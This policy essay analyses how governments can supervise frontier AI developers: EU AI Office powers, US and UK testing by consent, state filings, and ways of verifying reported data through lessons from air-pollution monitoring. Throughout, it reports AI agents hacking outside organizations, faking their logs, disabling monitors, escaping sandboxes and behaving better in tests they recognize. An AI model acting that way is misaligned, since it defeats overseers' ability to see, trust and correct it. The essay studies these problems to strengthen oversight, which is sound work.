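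The agency would need engineers who can understand what developers tell them, a mandate limited to the most capable systems and the most serious risks, and strong security for the information it collects. The engineers will be hard to hire because developers pay far more than governments. Wills hopes that some will accept a lower salary for the chance to serve the public and have real authority. But he worries about a weak form of capture, in which officials may come to defer to a developer because they expect to work there later or depend on its staff to explain the technology.

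Officials could also use their discretion arbitrarily. Earlier in 2026, the Trump administration designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose", according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. That dispute was over a customer's terms, not supervision, but it gives developers reason to ask how officials might use a power to delay their products.

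Wills concludes that none of these risks is strong enough to undermine the case for supervision, and points to its long use in banking, aviation, nuclear power and drug safety. The record in banking is mixed, however, and shows that supervisors with discretion over when to act can wait too long, even when they have excellent information. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, Federal Reserve supervisors had 31 unresolved findings against it. The Fed's own review concluded that they had seen many of the problems but had not pressed the bank hard enough to fix them.

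### The EU's compulsory powers

The EU comes closest to supervision in this sense. Its AI Office, a part of the European Commission, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. The table lists its main powers. ("Systemic risk" is the act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models.)

| Power | Condition | Publicly known use by early December 2026 |
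|---|---|---|
| Request documents and information | The information is necessary to assess compliance | Requests to more than 30 companies |
| Evaluate a model | The information received is insufficient, or there is a systemic risk to investigate | No compulsory evaluation |
| Request risk reduction | An evaluation raised serious and substantiated concern | None |
| Request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model | The step is necessary and appropriate | None |
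| Order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market | There is an urgent risk of serious damage and apparent evidence of a breach | None |
| Impose a fine | The Commission has sent its preliminary findings and heard the developer | None |

The Commission can ask for any documents the act requires a developer to keep, and for any further information the Commission needs to judge compliance. The developer must supply what the Commission requests, according to *Article 91*, the European Commission's online copy of that part of the act. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* puts the maximum fine for ignoring a request or obstructing an evaluation at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The higher figure applies, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. A developer with €20 billion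 in turnover could therefore be fined up to €600 million, about two hundred times New York's cap for a repeat violation.

If documents don't settle the question, the European Commission can test the model. *Article 92* also allows it to test a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the act's scientific panel of independent experts. Officials don't have to suspect a violation in that case, so this power is close to what Wills describes.

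The European Commission may ask for broader access than any private auditor has obtained. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it request a model's weights, its source code, the infrastructure that hosts it, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission may also require the developer to switch off any logging that would record what its officials do. Such logs could reveal the test questions, and a developer that read them might train its model to answer them well. The next test would then show less about how the model behaves elsewhere.

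The Commission may appoint outside experts to run these tests. When judging an expert's independence, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with developers over at least the previous 12 months. Such contracts don't automatically disqualify an expert, but the rule could make groups such as METR and Apollo Research harder to appoint, because they have recently agreed to work inside developers. Few other groups have as much experience with frontier models.

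Companies usually object to such access on the grounds that officials might reveal trade secrets. The regulation forbids the Commission from disclosing business secrets it obtains in its proceedings, with a limited exception for a company that faces a fine and needs to see the evidence, which may include a competitor's documents. The Commission can show the unredacted documents to outside lawyers and experts whom the company has named in advance, on condition that they pass nothing on. This seems enough to address the fear that a rival will read the file, although it can't prevent every leak.

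A regulator that stored copies of several developers' weights would be a more attractive target for a foreign intelligence service than any one developer. The Commission can avoid much of the risk of theft by testing models on the developers' own computers, which the regulation permits. But it still has to store some documents, and these may describe weaknesses that an attacker could use. The regulation therefore requires outside experts to maintain security protocols, and the Commission has to assess those protocols before it appoints the experts.

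Procedural rules also give some protection against arbitrary use. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of each request, and it must give a developer at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings before fining it. Interim measures are the main exception, because the Commission can order them before it opens proceedings. A regulator probably needs this power for emergencies, but it is also the power developers would fear most.

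### How the Commission has used its powers so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests in late August. Mätzler dates them to August 24 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq gives August 29. The earlier date is more likely, because Mätzler's firm represents developers in their dealings with the office and August 29 was a Saturday.

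According to Mondaq, one set of requests concerned security, testing by outside experts, and how developers monitor models already on the market. The other set, about training data summaries and copyright, went to more than 30 companies that had not published such summaries or joined informal talks with the office. Most of the requests therefore had little to do with dangerous behavior by AI agents, so the total number is a poor measure of how closely the Commission oversees safety.

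The safety inquiry became more specific in the autumn. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organizations. Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026), citing the Euronews report, adds that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. The office could still compel an answer when voluntary cooperation fell short.

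On November 6 the office sent the two companies further questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told journalists that it wanted to know how many incidents had happened, which models had caused them and which of the incidents had occurred in Europe, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She said the companies had filed incident reports, but these had not given the Commission an overall view, and it had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

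Her account shows the limits of even a strong power to demand information, because a developer can't hand over records it never kept. A developer that hasn't checked its agents' logs can truthfully tell the Commission only how many incidents it happened to notice. The Commission would have learned more if, before the incidents began, it had required a regular count of incidents along with the number of runs checked.

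The office has sources besides the developers. Mätzler notes that the office has opened one tool for complaints and another for whistleblowers. According to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), businesses that build products on someone else's model can file a formal complaint if they think its developer has broken the rules. These businesses run the models every day and may notice a change in behavior before an official does, though they can't see models that a developer has not released.

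It is doubtful that the office has enough staff to use its powers. In June it had more than 140 staff, with over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. By October it had about 125, according to *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* in The New Indian Express. The two counts may use different methods, so they don't prove that the office shrank as its enforcement work began. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the act, said in the same article that staffing was nowhere near enough to match the risks.

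Politics may restrain the Commission more than staff shortages do. Most frontier developers are American, and earlier European fines on US technology companies angered Washington. In an AFP report carried by The New Indian Express, an unnamed EU official conceded that the bloc might hesitate to use its full powers against US firms because Europe depends on their technology. If developers believe this, they will take the threat of a large fine less seriously.

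### Whether the act covers models under test

The July breach happened during a test, and some lawyers argue that the AI Act applies only to models on the market and exempts research and testing. Benifei and three other members of the European Parliament also warned that the current rules don't cover research, testing or development.

The Commission reads the act differently. An official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the Commission will not apply the rules during a test, but that the act applies if the model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. No court has ruled on this reading, and a company facing a fine would have good reason to contest it.

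Even if the Commission is right, its authority over an unreleased model would begin when the model escapes, so it might have no right to inspect the sandbox beforehand. According to Constantin, the Commission's first requests did ask whether models run in environments they can't break out of. A developer with a model on the European market has to answer questions about that model's security, and the Commission may learn something about the developer's unreleased models from the answers. A developer that sells nothing in Europe could object that the act doesn't yet apply to it.

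### Access by consent

The American and British governments test frontier models without a general legal right to do so. Their testing started before the EU's compulsory powers did and has produced useful findings, such as the British institute's count of unsanctioned actions in 122 test runs. But a developer can refuse a test, and a government can stop testing or publishing, and both happened in 2026.

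The White House planned to show its unpublished review framework only to participating companies, according to three people cited in Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*. The White House declined to comment. Axios noted that the executive order doesn't require publication.

National security is a good reason to keep the tests secret, because they could show hackers which attacks the government considers most dangerous, but it is a weaker reason to hide which companies the process covers, how long a review takes or who sees the results. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that more than two dozen organizations, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen, signed a letter asking the White House to release the framework. They argued that secrecy could entrench the largest developers,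 since smaller and open-source companies had mostly been left out of the discussions. Protect Democracy sued to obtain the framework and find out the legal authority behind it.

The federal testing center has also become less open. In June, administration officials told the center, then called CAISI, to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out the executive order, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Gizmodo summarized. The center was expected to keep testing models and to share its findings inside the government. The instruction came amid growing concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. Some officials thought the executive order gave a new group work the center was already doing.

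A short pause to settle who does what would have been defensible, but according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), the center was still not publishing in November. It had no permanent director, and two former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president might bring the center more attention and money. If the center published its results and methods, outsiders could begin to judge which side was right.

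The center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach used about $400,000 of computing in six days at OpenAI. Computing for 25 such investigations would use up the center's annual budget, leaving nothing for staff. These sums are small beside a frontier developer's revenue, and a legislature could recover them from the developers, which weakens the common objection that government testing costs too much.

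The UK's AI Security Institute lost access in a different way. In September, Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the institute for testing, but gave no explanation from the company. Some people in Britain feared that only the US government would end up reviewing frontier models. On the same day, Anthropic promised "wide-ranging access" to a private group that had investigated OpenAI's incidents, so it still accepted outside scrutiny, but from a group it had chosen.

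When a developer refuses a test, the public loses that result, and the remaining results may understate the risk. Suppose an institute has tested four of a developer's models and found 1, 2, 2 and 3 unauthorized actions per thousand runs. The fifth model would score 12, and the developer, which has seen similar results in its own tests, withholds it. The institute's average stays at 2, when a complete record would show 4, and its series of comparable measurements ends just as the risk rises. Nothing suggests that Anthropic declined for this reason, but outsiders can't rule out that motive when a developer may refuse without giving a reason.

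Publicity can make developers' consent to testing more reliable. If the public knows which models a developer has submitted, customers and journalists can ask about the ones it held back, and a developer with good results has a reason to volunteer. Anthropic's decision became news because people expected the British institute to test its models. Under the unpublished American framework, a developer could decline testing and few people outside the government would know.

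A government can also keep the advantages of cooperation while holding a legal power in reserve. Under the AI Act, the AI Office may begin a "structured dialogue" with a developer before it demands documents or access. A developer that cooperates avoids a formal order, but the office can compel it to comply if it stops cooperating. In the United States, by contrast, Mission Local reported that members of Congress asked OpenAI for key records about the breach "to little avail".

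### What makes filings usable: New York and California

The American states can't demand access to a model as the Commission can, but they will receive incident reports and summaries of internal risk. Someone has to read these documents, notice what is missing and act on it. New York has planned for this more fully than California, but its law doesn't take effect until January 1, 2027, so nobody knows yet how well the plan will work.

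New York's DIGIT office exists to carry out the RAISE Act. Large developers covered by the law must register, so the office will know who they are and can tell when a quarterly summary is missing. An office that reads every developer's filings can also compare them. If four developers describe attempts by their agents to evade monitoring and a fifth describes none, the fifth may have safer agents or may not be looking for such attempts, and an official can ask the developer which is true.

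The state can charge developers fees to pay for this work. If the office cost $10 million a year and five developers split the bill equally, each would pay $2 million, or at most 0.4% of revenue for a company above the $500 million revenue threshold. Taxpayers would pay little, and the budget would depend less on each year's politics. A regulator funded by the companies it oversees might hesitate to offend them, but the risk is smaller than with a private auditor because a developer can't switch to another regulator. The risk is smaller still if the law sets the fee so that the company can't negotiate it.

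For technical help, DIGIT can turn to the new New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University. According to The Paypers, the center has $55 million in donations and capital, and it will evaluate advanced AI systems independently and work with DIGIT to review developers' safety frameworks. This could ease the government's shortage of engineers, since a university may be able to hire researchers more easily than a financial regulator can. The center will probably need developers' consent to test unreleased models, which is the same weakness the British institute has.

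DIGIT will also need prosecutors, because the Attorney General brings the cases that carry most of the penalties. The Attorney General's new AI enforcement unit has lawyers who can learn the subject and pursue what DIGIT finds. The two offices will have to agree on when DIGIT should refer a suspicion and how much of a confidential filing it may include. Otherwise, a broken commitment that DIGIT notices might never reach court.

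California divides the same work among its emergency office, its Attorney General and its Department of Technology, three offices that mainly do other work. At the August hearing, more than seven months after SB 53 took effect, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan doubted that anyone was complying with it. Mission Local reports that she also called it "no secret" that no developer met the law's thresholds for an incident report when the law passed.

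Her remark doesn't show that developers were breaking the law, and several had published frameworks before the law required them. But with a list of covered companies, a state official could have answered part of her question in an afternoon by checking whether each had published a framework and sent its quarterly summaries. Finding out whether a company follows its framework would take much longer and require access to its staff and records.

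California's Attorney General investigated the breach and later sued OpenAI, so a state can enforce its laws without a dedicated office. But his investigation began after OpenAI disclosed the breach. To find violations that companies don't disclose, a state needs officials who regularly read their filings.

### Sharing information between governments

These offices will produce partial records. Three states, the EU, and the American and British testing bodies may each learn something about the same developer. One agency might hear of an AI agent that disabled its monitor in March, and another of a similar event in June. Unless the agencies can share what they know, each may treat its event as an isolated fault rather than part of a pattern.

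Some state laws limit such comparisons. New York allows only authorized staff to see summaries of internal risk, and Arnold and Llerena criticize state limits on sharing what states learn about internal use. They argue that these assessments are perhaps the most likely source of information that matters to national security, where the federal government usually has more authority and expertise than a state. The developer has also done most of the work once it has written the report, so sharing it with a second reader adds little work.

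Each new reader adds a risk of leaks, and a developer that expects its report to circulate widely may write a vaguer one. Agencies could reduce both problems by sharing a finding without the full file. California could tell New York and CAISSI, the renamed federal center, that an agent had escaped through a certain kind of software flaw, without sharing the developer's name or code. If the flaw affects a product that many companies use, the state should also be able to warn them, a power Arnold and Llerena want governments to have. But to investigate a particular company, the second agency would need the original documents, under confidentiality rules at least as strict as the first agency's.

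Sharing with allies requires an agreement as well. Arnold and Llerena explain that Article 78(5) of the AI Act allows the Commission and EU member states to exchange confidential information with countries that have signed suitable confidentiality arrangements. They think such an arrangement would benefit the United States, because the AI Office may soon hold information relevant to American security. It isn't clear that Washington would offer much in return. Axios couldn't establish whether foreign governments can count as "trusted partners" with early access under the US framework.

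Without a settled arrangement, a regulator may wait months to test a foreign model. This happened to the EU with Mythos after the US government issued export control orders, The New Indian Express reports, and an EU official admitted that it could happen again. The United States has a legitimate interest in controlling where a model with advanced hacking capabilities goes, but a European power to demand access is much weaker if the developer can reply that American law forbids it to comply. The EU and the United States could agree in advance to let officials test such a model on computers in the United States, so that the weights never leave the country.

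## Checking that reported data are true

When one government passes a developer's report to another, it also passes on any false figures in it. A legal right to data doesn't ensure that the data are true, especially if the people reporting them know when and how the regulator will check. The best evidence on this problem comes from air pollution monitoring, because a satellite can measure the air above a monitor whether or not the monitor is running.

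### Cleaner air on monitored days

The US Clean Air Act limits particulates in outdoor air. State and local governments run the monitors, and the EPA uses the readings to decide which counties meet the limits. A county that keeps failing can lose federal highway money, and new factories there must cut emissions as far as technology allows, whatever the cost. Many monitors run only every sixth day, because a technician has to collect a filter from each one and send it to a laboratory. By the EPA's estimates, a site cost about $21,000 a year on this schedule and $41,000 with daily readings, so the schedule saved about $12 million a year across roughly 600 sites. But the EPA publishes the dates for the whole year in advance, so local governments and factories can find out which days these monitors will be off.

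Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, tested whether anyone took advantage of this. He used data from a NASA satellite that passes over at about 10:30 each morning and measures how much sunlight airborne particles block. He compared monitored with unmonitored days around 1,193 sites from 2001 to 2013. Weather, traffic and factory shifts don't follow the six-day monitoring cycle, so pollution should have been similar on both kinds of day. But there was 1.6% less particulate pollution on monitored days, about the same as the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. The gap exceeded 7% when the county's readings in the previous month had been above the annual limit, and there was no gap when they had been far below it.

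Zou then looked for the same gap where nobody had a reason to create one. He found none around sites that took readings every day, or around more than 800 sites that mostly followed the six-day schedule but measured pollutants with no legal limit. He also examined 490 sites that closed during the period, and used the national calendar to identify the days when each would have taken readings after closing. The gap was about 2.1% while the sites were running and disappeared once they had closed.

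After a monitoring site closed, pollution rose on the days it used to monitor and hardly changed on other days. Polluters therefore seem to have cut emissions on monitored days without shifting them to other days. It is less clear who arranged these cuts. The EPA penalizes counties, not individual factories, so one factory gains little by cutting emissions alone. Local governments may have helped, since they were about 10% more likely to issue a warning asking residents to pollute less on a monitored day than on other days.

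In such a county, the average can be wrong even if every reading is accurate. Suppose a monitor records an average of 14.5 micrograms per cubic meter, just under the annual limit of 15 at the time, and pollution is 7% higher on the five days in six when the monitor is off. The true average is then about 15.3, over the limit.

### Unpredictable timing

An inspector who visits a factory every sixth day makes five visits in a 30-day month. An owner who knows the dates can break the factory's permit on the other 25 days unseen. If the inspector instead rolls a die every morning and visits only on a six, the average is still five visits, but the owner can't tell which days are safe. If the owner breaks the permit on n days, the chance that the inspector misses all of them is (5/6)^n, which is 83% for one day, 16% for ten days and about 0.4% for 30 days.

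The daily draws have to be independent. If the inspector instead picked one random day in each six-day period, the owner would know after each visit that there would be no more inspections that period. On average, this would leave two and a half days per period that the owner knew were free of inspection.

Random visits are harder to organize than scheduled ones. Zou points out that collecting and analyzing filters takes a lot of planned work, and that a random schedule drawn up at the start of the year might leak to local polluters. More frequent measurement is an alternative. Around monitors that ran every third day, the gap in pollution between monitored and unmonitored days was under 0.3%, too small to distinguish from zero.

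For AI developers, the equivalent is an unannounced audit. An AI regulator has one advantage over an air inspector, because an agent's logs can be kept and checked later. Each quarter, the regulator could pick five past dates at random and demand the complete logs for those dates within 24 hours. The developer couldn't change how it had acted on those dates, though it could still delete or edit the logs. The yearly audits in Illinois will give much more warning, because the developer hires the auditor and will know roughly when the work begins.

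The comparison with air pollution fails when an auditor tests the model itself, because the model may recognize the test and behave differently. Hiding the date from the company's staff is therefore not enough. A bad result still shows that the model can misbehave, but a good result is weaker evidence, because the model may behave well only in tests.

Running more tests doesn't correct the error that arises when a model behaves better in tests it recognizes. Suppose a model exceeds its instructions in 10 of every 1,000 ordinary tasks but in only 1 of every 1,000 tests it recognizes. If it recognizes 80% of tests and treats the rest as ordinary tasks, the tests will show a rate of 2.8 per 1,000. Ten times as many tests would make that figure more precise but bring it no closer to 10. A regulator can look for this error by comparing the test results with a random sample of logs from daily use.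 A large difference would be a warning, although it could also arise because daily tasks differ from tests in other ways.

### Data that go missing on bad days

In September 2013, officials closed two of the three lanes from Fort Lee, New Jersey, to the George Washington Bridge for five days as political retribution. A pollution monitor in nearby Jersey City was not working during the resulting traffic jams. It collected no data for 13 days, its longest gap in a decade. The EPA investigated and blamed an equipment malfunction.

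Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, checked whether this monitor tended to stop when the air was bad. They used local pollution alerts to identify days when officials expected dirty air. The monitor normally produced data on 88% of days. In the week around each of 21 alerts, the share was 10 percentage points lower, and on the day of the alert and the day before, it was almost 29 points lower. When the researchers replaced the real alert dates with random ones 5,000 times, a weekly difference as large as the real one came up only 1.4% of the time.

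They ran the same test on 1,359 monitors in 167 counties. Nearly 12% showed a statistically significant change around alerts, mostly a loss of data, compared with the roughly 5% expected by chance. The suspicious monitors clustered in 14 metropolitan areas and were more common in counties that had broken the federal limits. In and around Phoenix, 23 of 86 monitors were suspicious.

EPA officials told the researchers that local agencies might take a monitor offline for maintenance to prepare for a pollution episode. The test can't rule out this innocent explanation for any particular monitor. Either way, the record is missing some of the most polluted days. Using readings from nearby monitors and other data, Mu and colleagues estimated that fine particulates at the suspicious monitors were above 15 micrograms on 23% of the missing days.

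The EPA's rules did little to discourage these gaps. A monitor could usually miss up to a quarter of its scheduled readings every three months, and the agency ignored the missing days when it judged compliance. The EPA has a stricter rule in its Acid Rain Program, under which power plants trade permits to emit sulfur dioxide. If too much of a plant's data is missing, the agency fills the gaps with the plant's highest recent reading, Zou said in an interview with Resources Radio, a podcast from the research organization Resources for the Future. Zou said compliance with the program's data requirements is very high.

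A regulator could apply the same rule to AI developers. Suppose a developer does the same number of agent runs every day. Its logs for 90 days show an average of 2 unauthorized actions per 1,000 runs, with 15 on the worst day. The logs for another 10 days are missing, and the true rate on those days was 12. The developer's average would be 3 with complete logs, but it is 2 if the regulator ignores the missing days. If the regulator enters 15 for each missing day, the average becomes 3.3, so the developer gets a lower average by keeping its logs.

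The rule doesn't work if the missing days were worse than any recorded day, because the developer still gains by losing the logs. The regulator would have to investigate long gaps and gaps that coincide with known incidents. The rule also penalizes accidents, such as a failed disk, so it should tolerate a small amount of missing data.

The comparison with power plants is weaker for the many AI filings that consist of text, because there is no "highest recent reading" to substitute for a missing summary of catastrophic risk. But if a model has no current assessment, a regulator could place it in the highest risk category until the developer supplies one.

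### Records that someone can change

If a company is penalized for missing data, it has more reason to invent data. China had a similar problem. Its central government judged city leaders partly on air quality, but before 2013 local environmental bureaus collected the readings and submitted them without outside validation. The bureaus could leave out the dirtiest hours or report a lower number. The government then connected the monitors to a system that sent readings to the capital in real time.

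*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2019) compared reports from 654 stations in 123 cities just before and just after each station joined the system. The stations joined on different dates. Reported levels of PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometers across) rose by 35% on average. Satellite data showed no such jump, and the instruments that measured PM10 were the same as before, so the air had probably not become dirtier. The new system also required at least 20 hours of data for a daily average, up from 12, so part of the difference may reflect hours that cities used to leave out rather than numbers they invented.

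Greenstone and colleagues found significant underreporting in 33 of the 74 cities they could analyze separately, and it tended to be worse in poorer and more polluted cities. Garnache, Ghosh and Gibney (2024), in *Replication*, repeated the analysis with different weather data and methods, and the main result held. They found some sign of a jump in the satellite data for one subset, but it was too small to matter.

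For AI, the nearest equivalent is a tamper-evident log. Software computes a short code, called a hash, from each entry together with the hash of the entry before it. If someone changes one character in an old entry, that entry's hash changes, and so does every later one. The developer sends the regulator the latest hash every day. If the regulator later asks for the full log, it can recompute the hashes and check them against the ones it received. It doesn't have to store the log in the meantime, so there is little for anyone to steal from it.

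A matching hash shows that nobody has changed an entry since the developer sent the hash, but not that the entry was true. In the Hugging Face case, investigators reported that OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their logs. The software that records what agents do therefore has to run on a system the agents can't reach.

Local officials in China exploited the same weakness in the automated monitors. Some sprayed water near the sensors, and officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026, *Strategic Capture of Monitors*). In 2016, the central government took the stations away from the cities and hired six private firms to run them. It paid the firms itself and assigned each one cities in several provinces, so that none would depend on local officials. But a city could still hire the firm running its stations to do other work, such as monitoring industrial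 zones.

Fisman and colleagues examined pairs of cities and firms that signed at least one of these other contracts from 2015 to 2018. In 2015, about 12.5% of the pairs signed one in a typical quarter. After the reform, the share rose by 16.6 percentage points more for firms that ran the city's stations than for the other firms.

After a city signed such a contract, the pollution reported by its stations fell, while satellite estimates didn't change. By a rough calculation, this undid 65% to 130% of the improvement the reform had brought in those cities. The increase in contracts came from cities whose leaders were still young enough for promotion. Local authorities also took fewer actions against factories near the stations over air pollution. The cities chose whether to sign, so other differences between them may explain part of the result. Satellite estimates also track ground readings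 only loosely. Still, the pattern is hard to explain if the contracts had no influence on the firms.

Paying auditors from a common pool, as in the Gujarat experiment, would not have prevented this, because the cities weren't paying for the monitoring. An outside firm that keeps or checks a developer's logs should therefore have no other business with that developer. Such a ban would shrink an already small group of candidates. Fisman and colleagues suspect that a similar ban in China might have discouraged firms from bidding to run the stations.

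### A second independent source

Satellites were useful in these studies because the people reporting the data didn't control them. Beijing residents had another such source for years after the US embassy began posting hourly readings of fine particulates in 2008. According to Greenstone and colleagues, the readings were usually higher than the official figures and led the public to doubt those figures. CREA, a research group that studies energy and air pollution, describes the embassy monitor in *U.S. embassy AQ data halt* as the city's only public, independent check on the government's figures.

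An independent source lasts only as long as its owner maintains it. The US government shut down its web page of air-quality readings from embassies on March 4, 2025, according to the science magazine Eos. Companies may also oppose the use of outside data. In West Virginia, legislators offered a version of a bill that would have let regulators consider readings from residents' own monitors, but industry refused to support it, the news organization Floodlight reported.

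Some of a developer's work leaves records outside the company. A cloud provider, which rents out computers, knows how many chips a customer used and for how long. If 40,000 chips ran for 90 days at 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second each, they would do about 1.2 × 10^26 operations in total. A developer that reported a training run of 6 × 10^25 operations, below the threshold in the state laws, would have to explain the difference.

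If a cloud provider's bill doesn't match a developer's report, there might be a good explanation, because the bill doesn't show whether the chips trained one large model, trained several small ones or answered customers' questions. It also doesn't show how any model behaved. Some developers, such as Google, own their data centers, so there may be no outside provider's bill to check. Some cloud providers have invested in developers they serve, as Amazon has in Anthropic, so they are less independent sources than satellite images.

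Reports from victims are closer to outcome data. Hugging Face, for example, detected the July breach before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. If a regulator has separate lists of incidents from developers and victims, it can even estimate how many incidents are on neither list, much as biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. If the first list has a incidents, the second has b, and m incidents are on both, the total is roughly

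a × b / m.

If developers report 40 incidents, victims report 20, and 8 are on both lists, the estimated total is 100. The two lists together contain 52 incidents, so about 48 would be missing from both. The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. In practice, a dramatic incident is likely to be on both, which makes the estimate too low. The method also can't count incidents that never affected anyone outside the company, so it doesn't help with most internal deployment.

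### Whistleblowers

Employees can report on conduct that no outsider can observe. They are especially useful for detecting false data, because falsifying a record usually requires someone to order it and someone to carry it out. If 20 people know about a false report and each has an independent 5% chance of telling the regulator, the chance that at least one does is 64%, compared with 14% if only three people know. A company that lets AI agents write its logs and prepare its reports may have very few people who would notice a false one.

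Employees are also less likely to speak up if they expect to suffer for it. California's SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. They may report to the Attorney General, federal authorities, or managers and colleagues with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide a way to report anonymously inside the company.

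But this protection covers only employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who maintains the logging system may be the first to see that someone has deleted a week of records, but it is unclear whether the law would protect that engineer. More general whistleblower laws might, but employees should be able to tell whether they are protected without consulting a lawyer. A state could remove the doubt by protecting anyone, including contractors, who reports false or missing safety data.

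### Repeat measurement

A regulator can also repeat some of the developer's measurements, as engineers repeated some of the auditors' readings in Gujarat. For AI, an official could reread a random sample of agent runs that the developer had classified as harmless. Suppose a developer checked 100,000 runs in a quarter and reported 20 control incidents. The official rereads 1,000 of the others and finds 5 more. That suggests the developer missed about 500 incidents, with a 95% Wilson interval of roughly 200 to 1,200.

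This would not prove that the developer had lied, because two careful readers may disagree about whether an agent exceeded its instructions. The regulator can measure how often such disagreements occur by having two of its own reviewers classify the same runs separately. Finding 5 extra incidents is weak evidence of dishonesty if the reviewers disagree on 5 runs in every 1,000, but stronger evidence if they almost never disagree.

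Repeating a test is harder than rereading a log. A model can respond differently each time, so a second team has to run the test many times and compare rates. The team also needs the same version of the model, with the same tools and instructions, but the developer may have deactivated that version, as happened in the Hugging Face inquiry. A regulator that wants to repeat tests should require developers to keep each tested version and its settings for a fixed period after they report the results.
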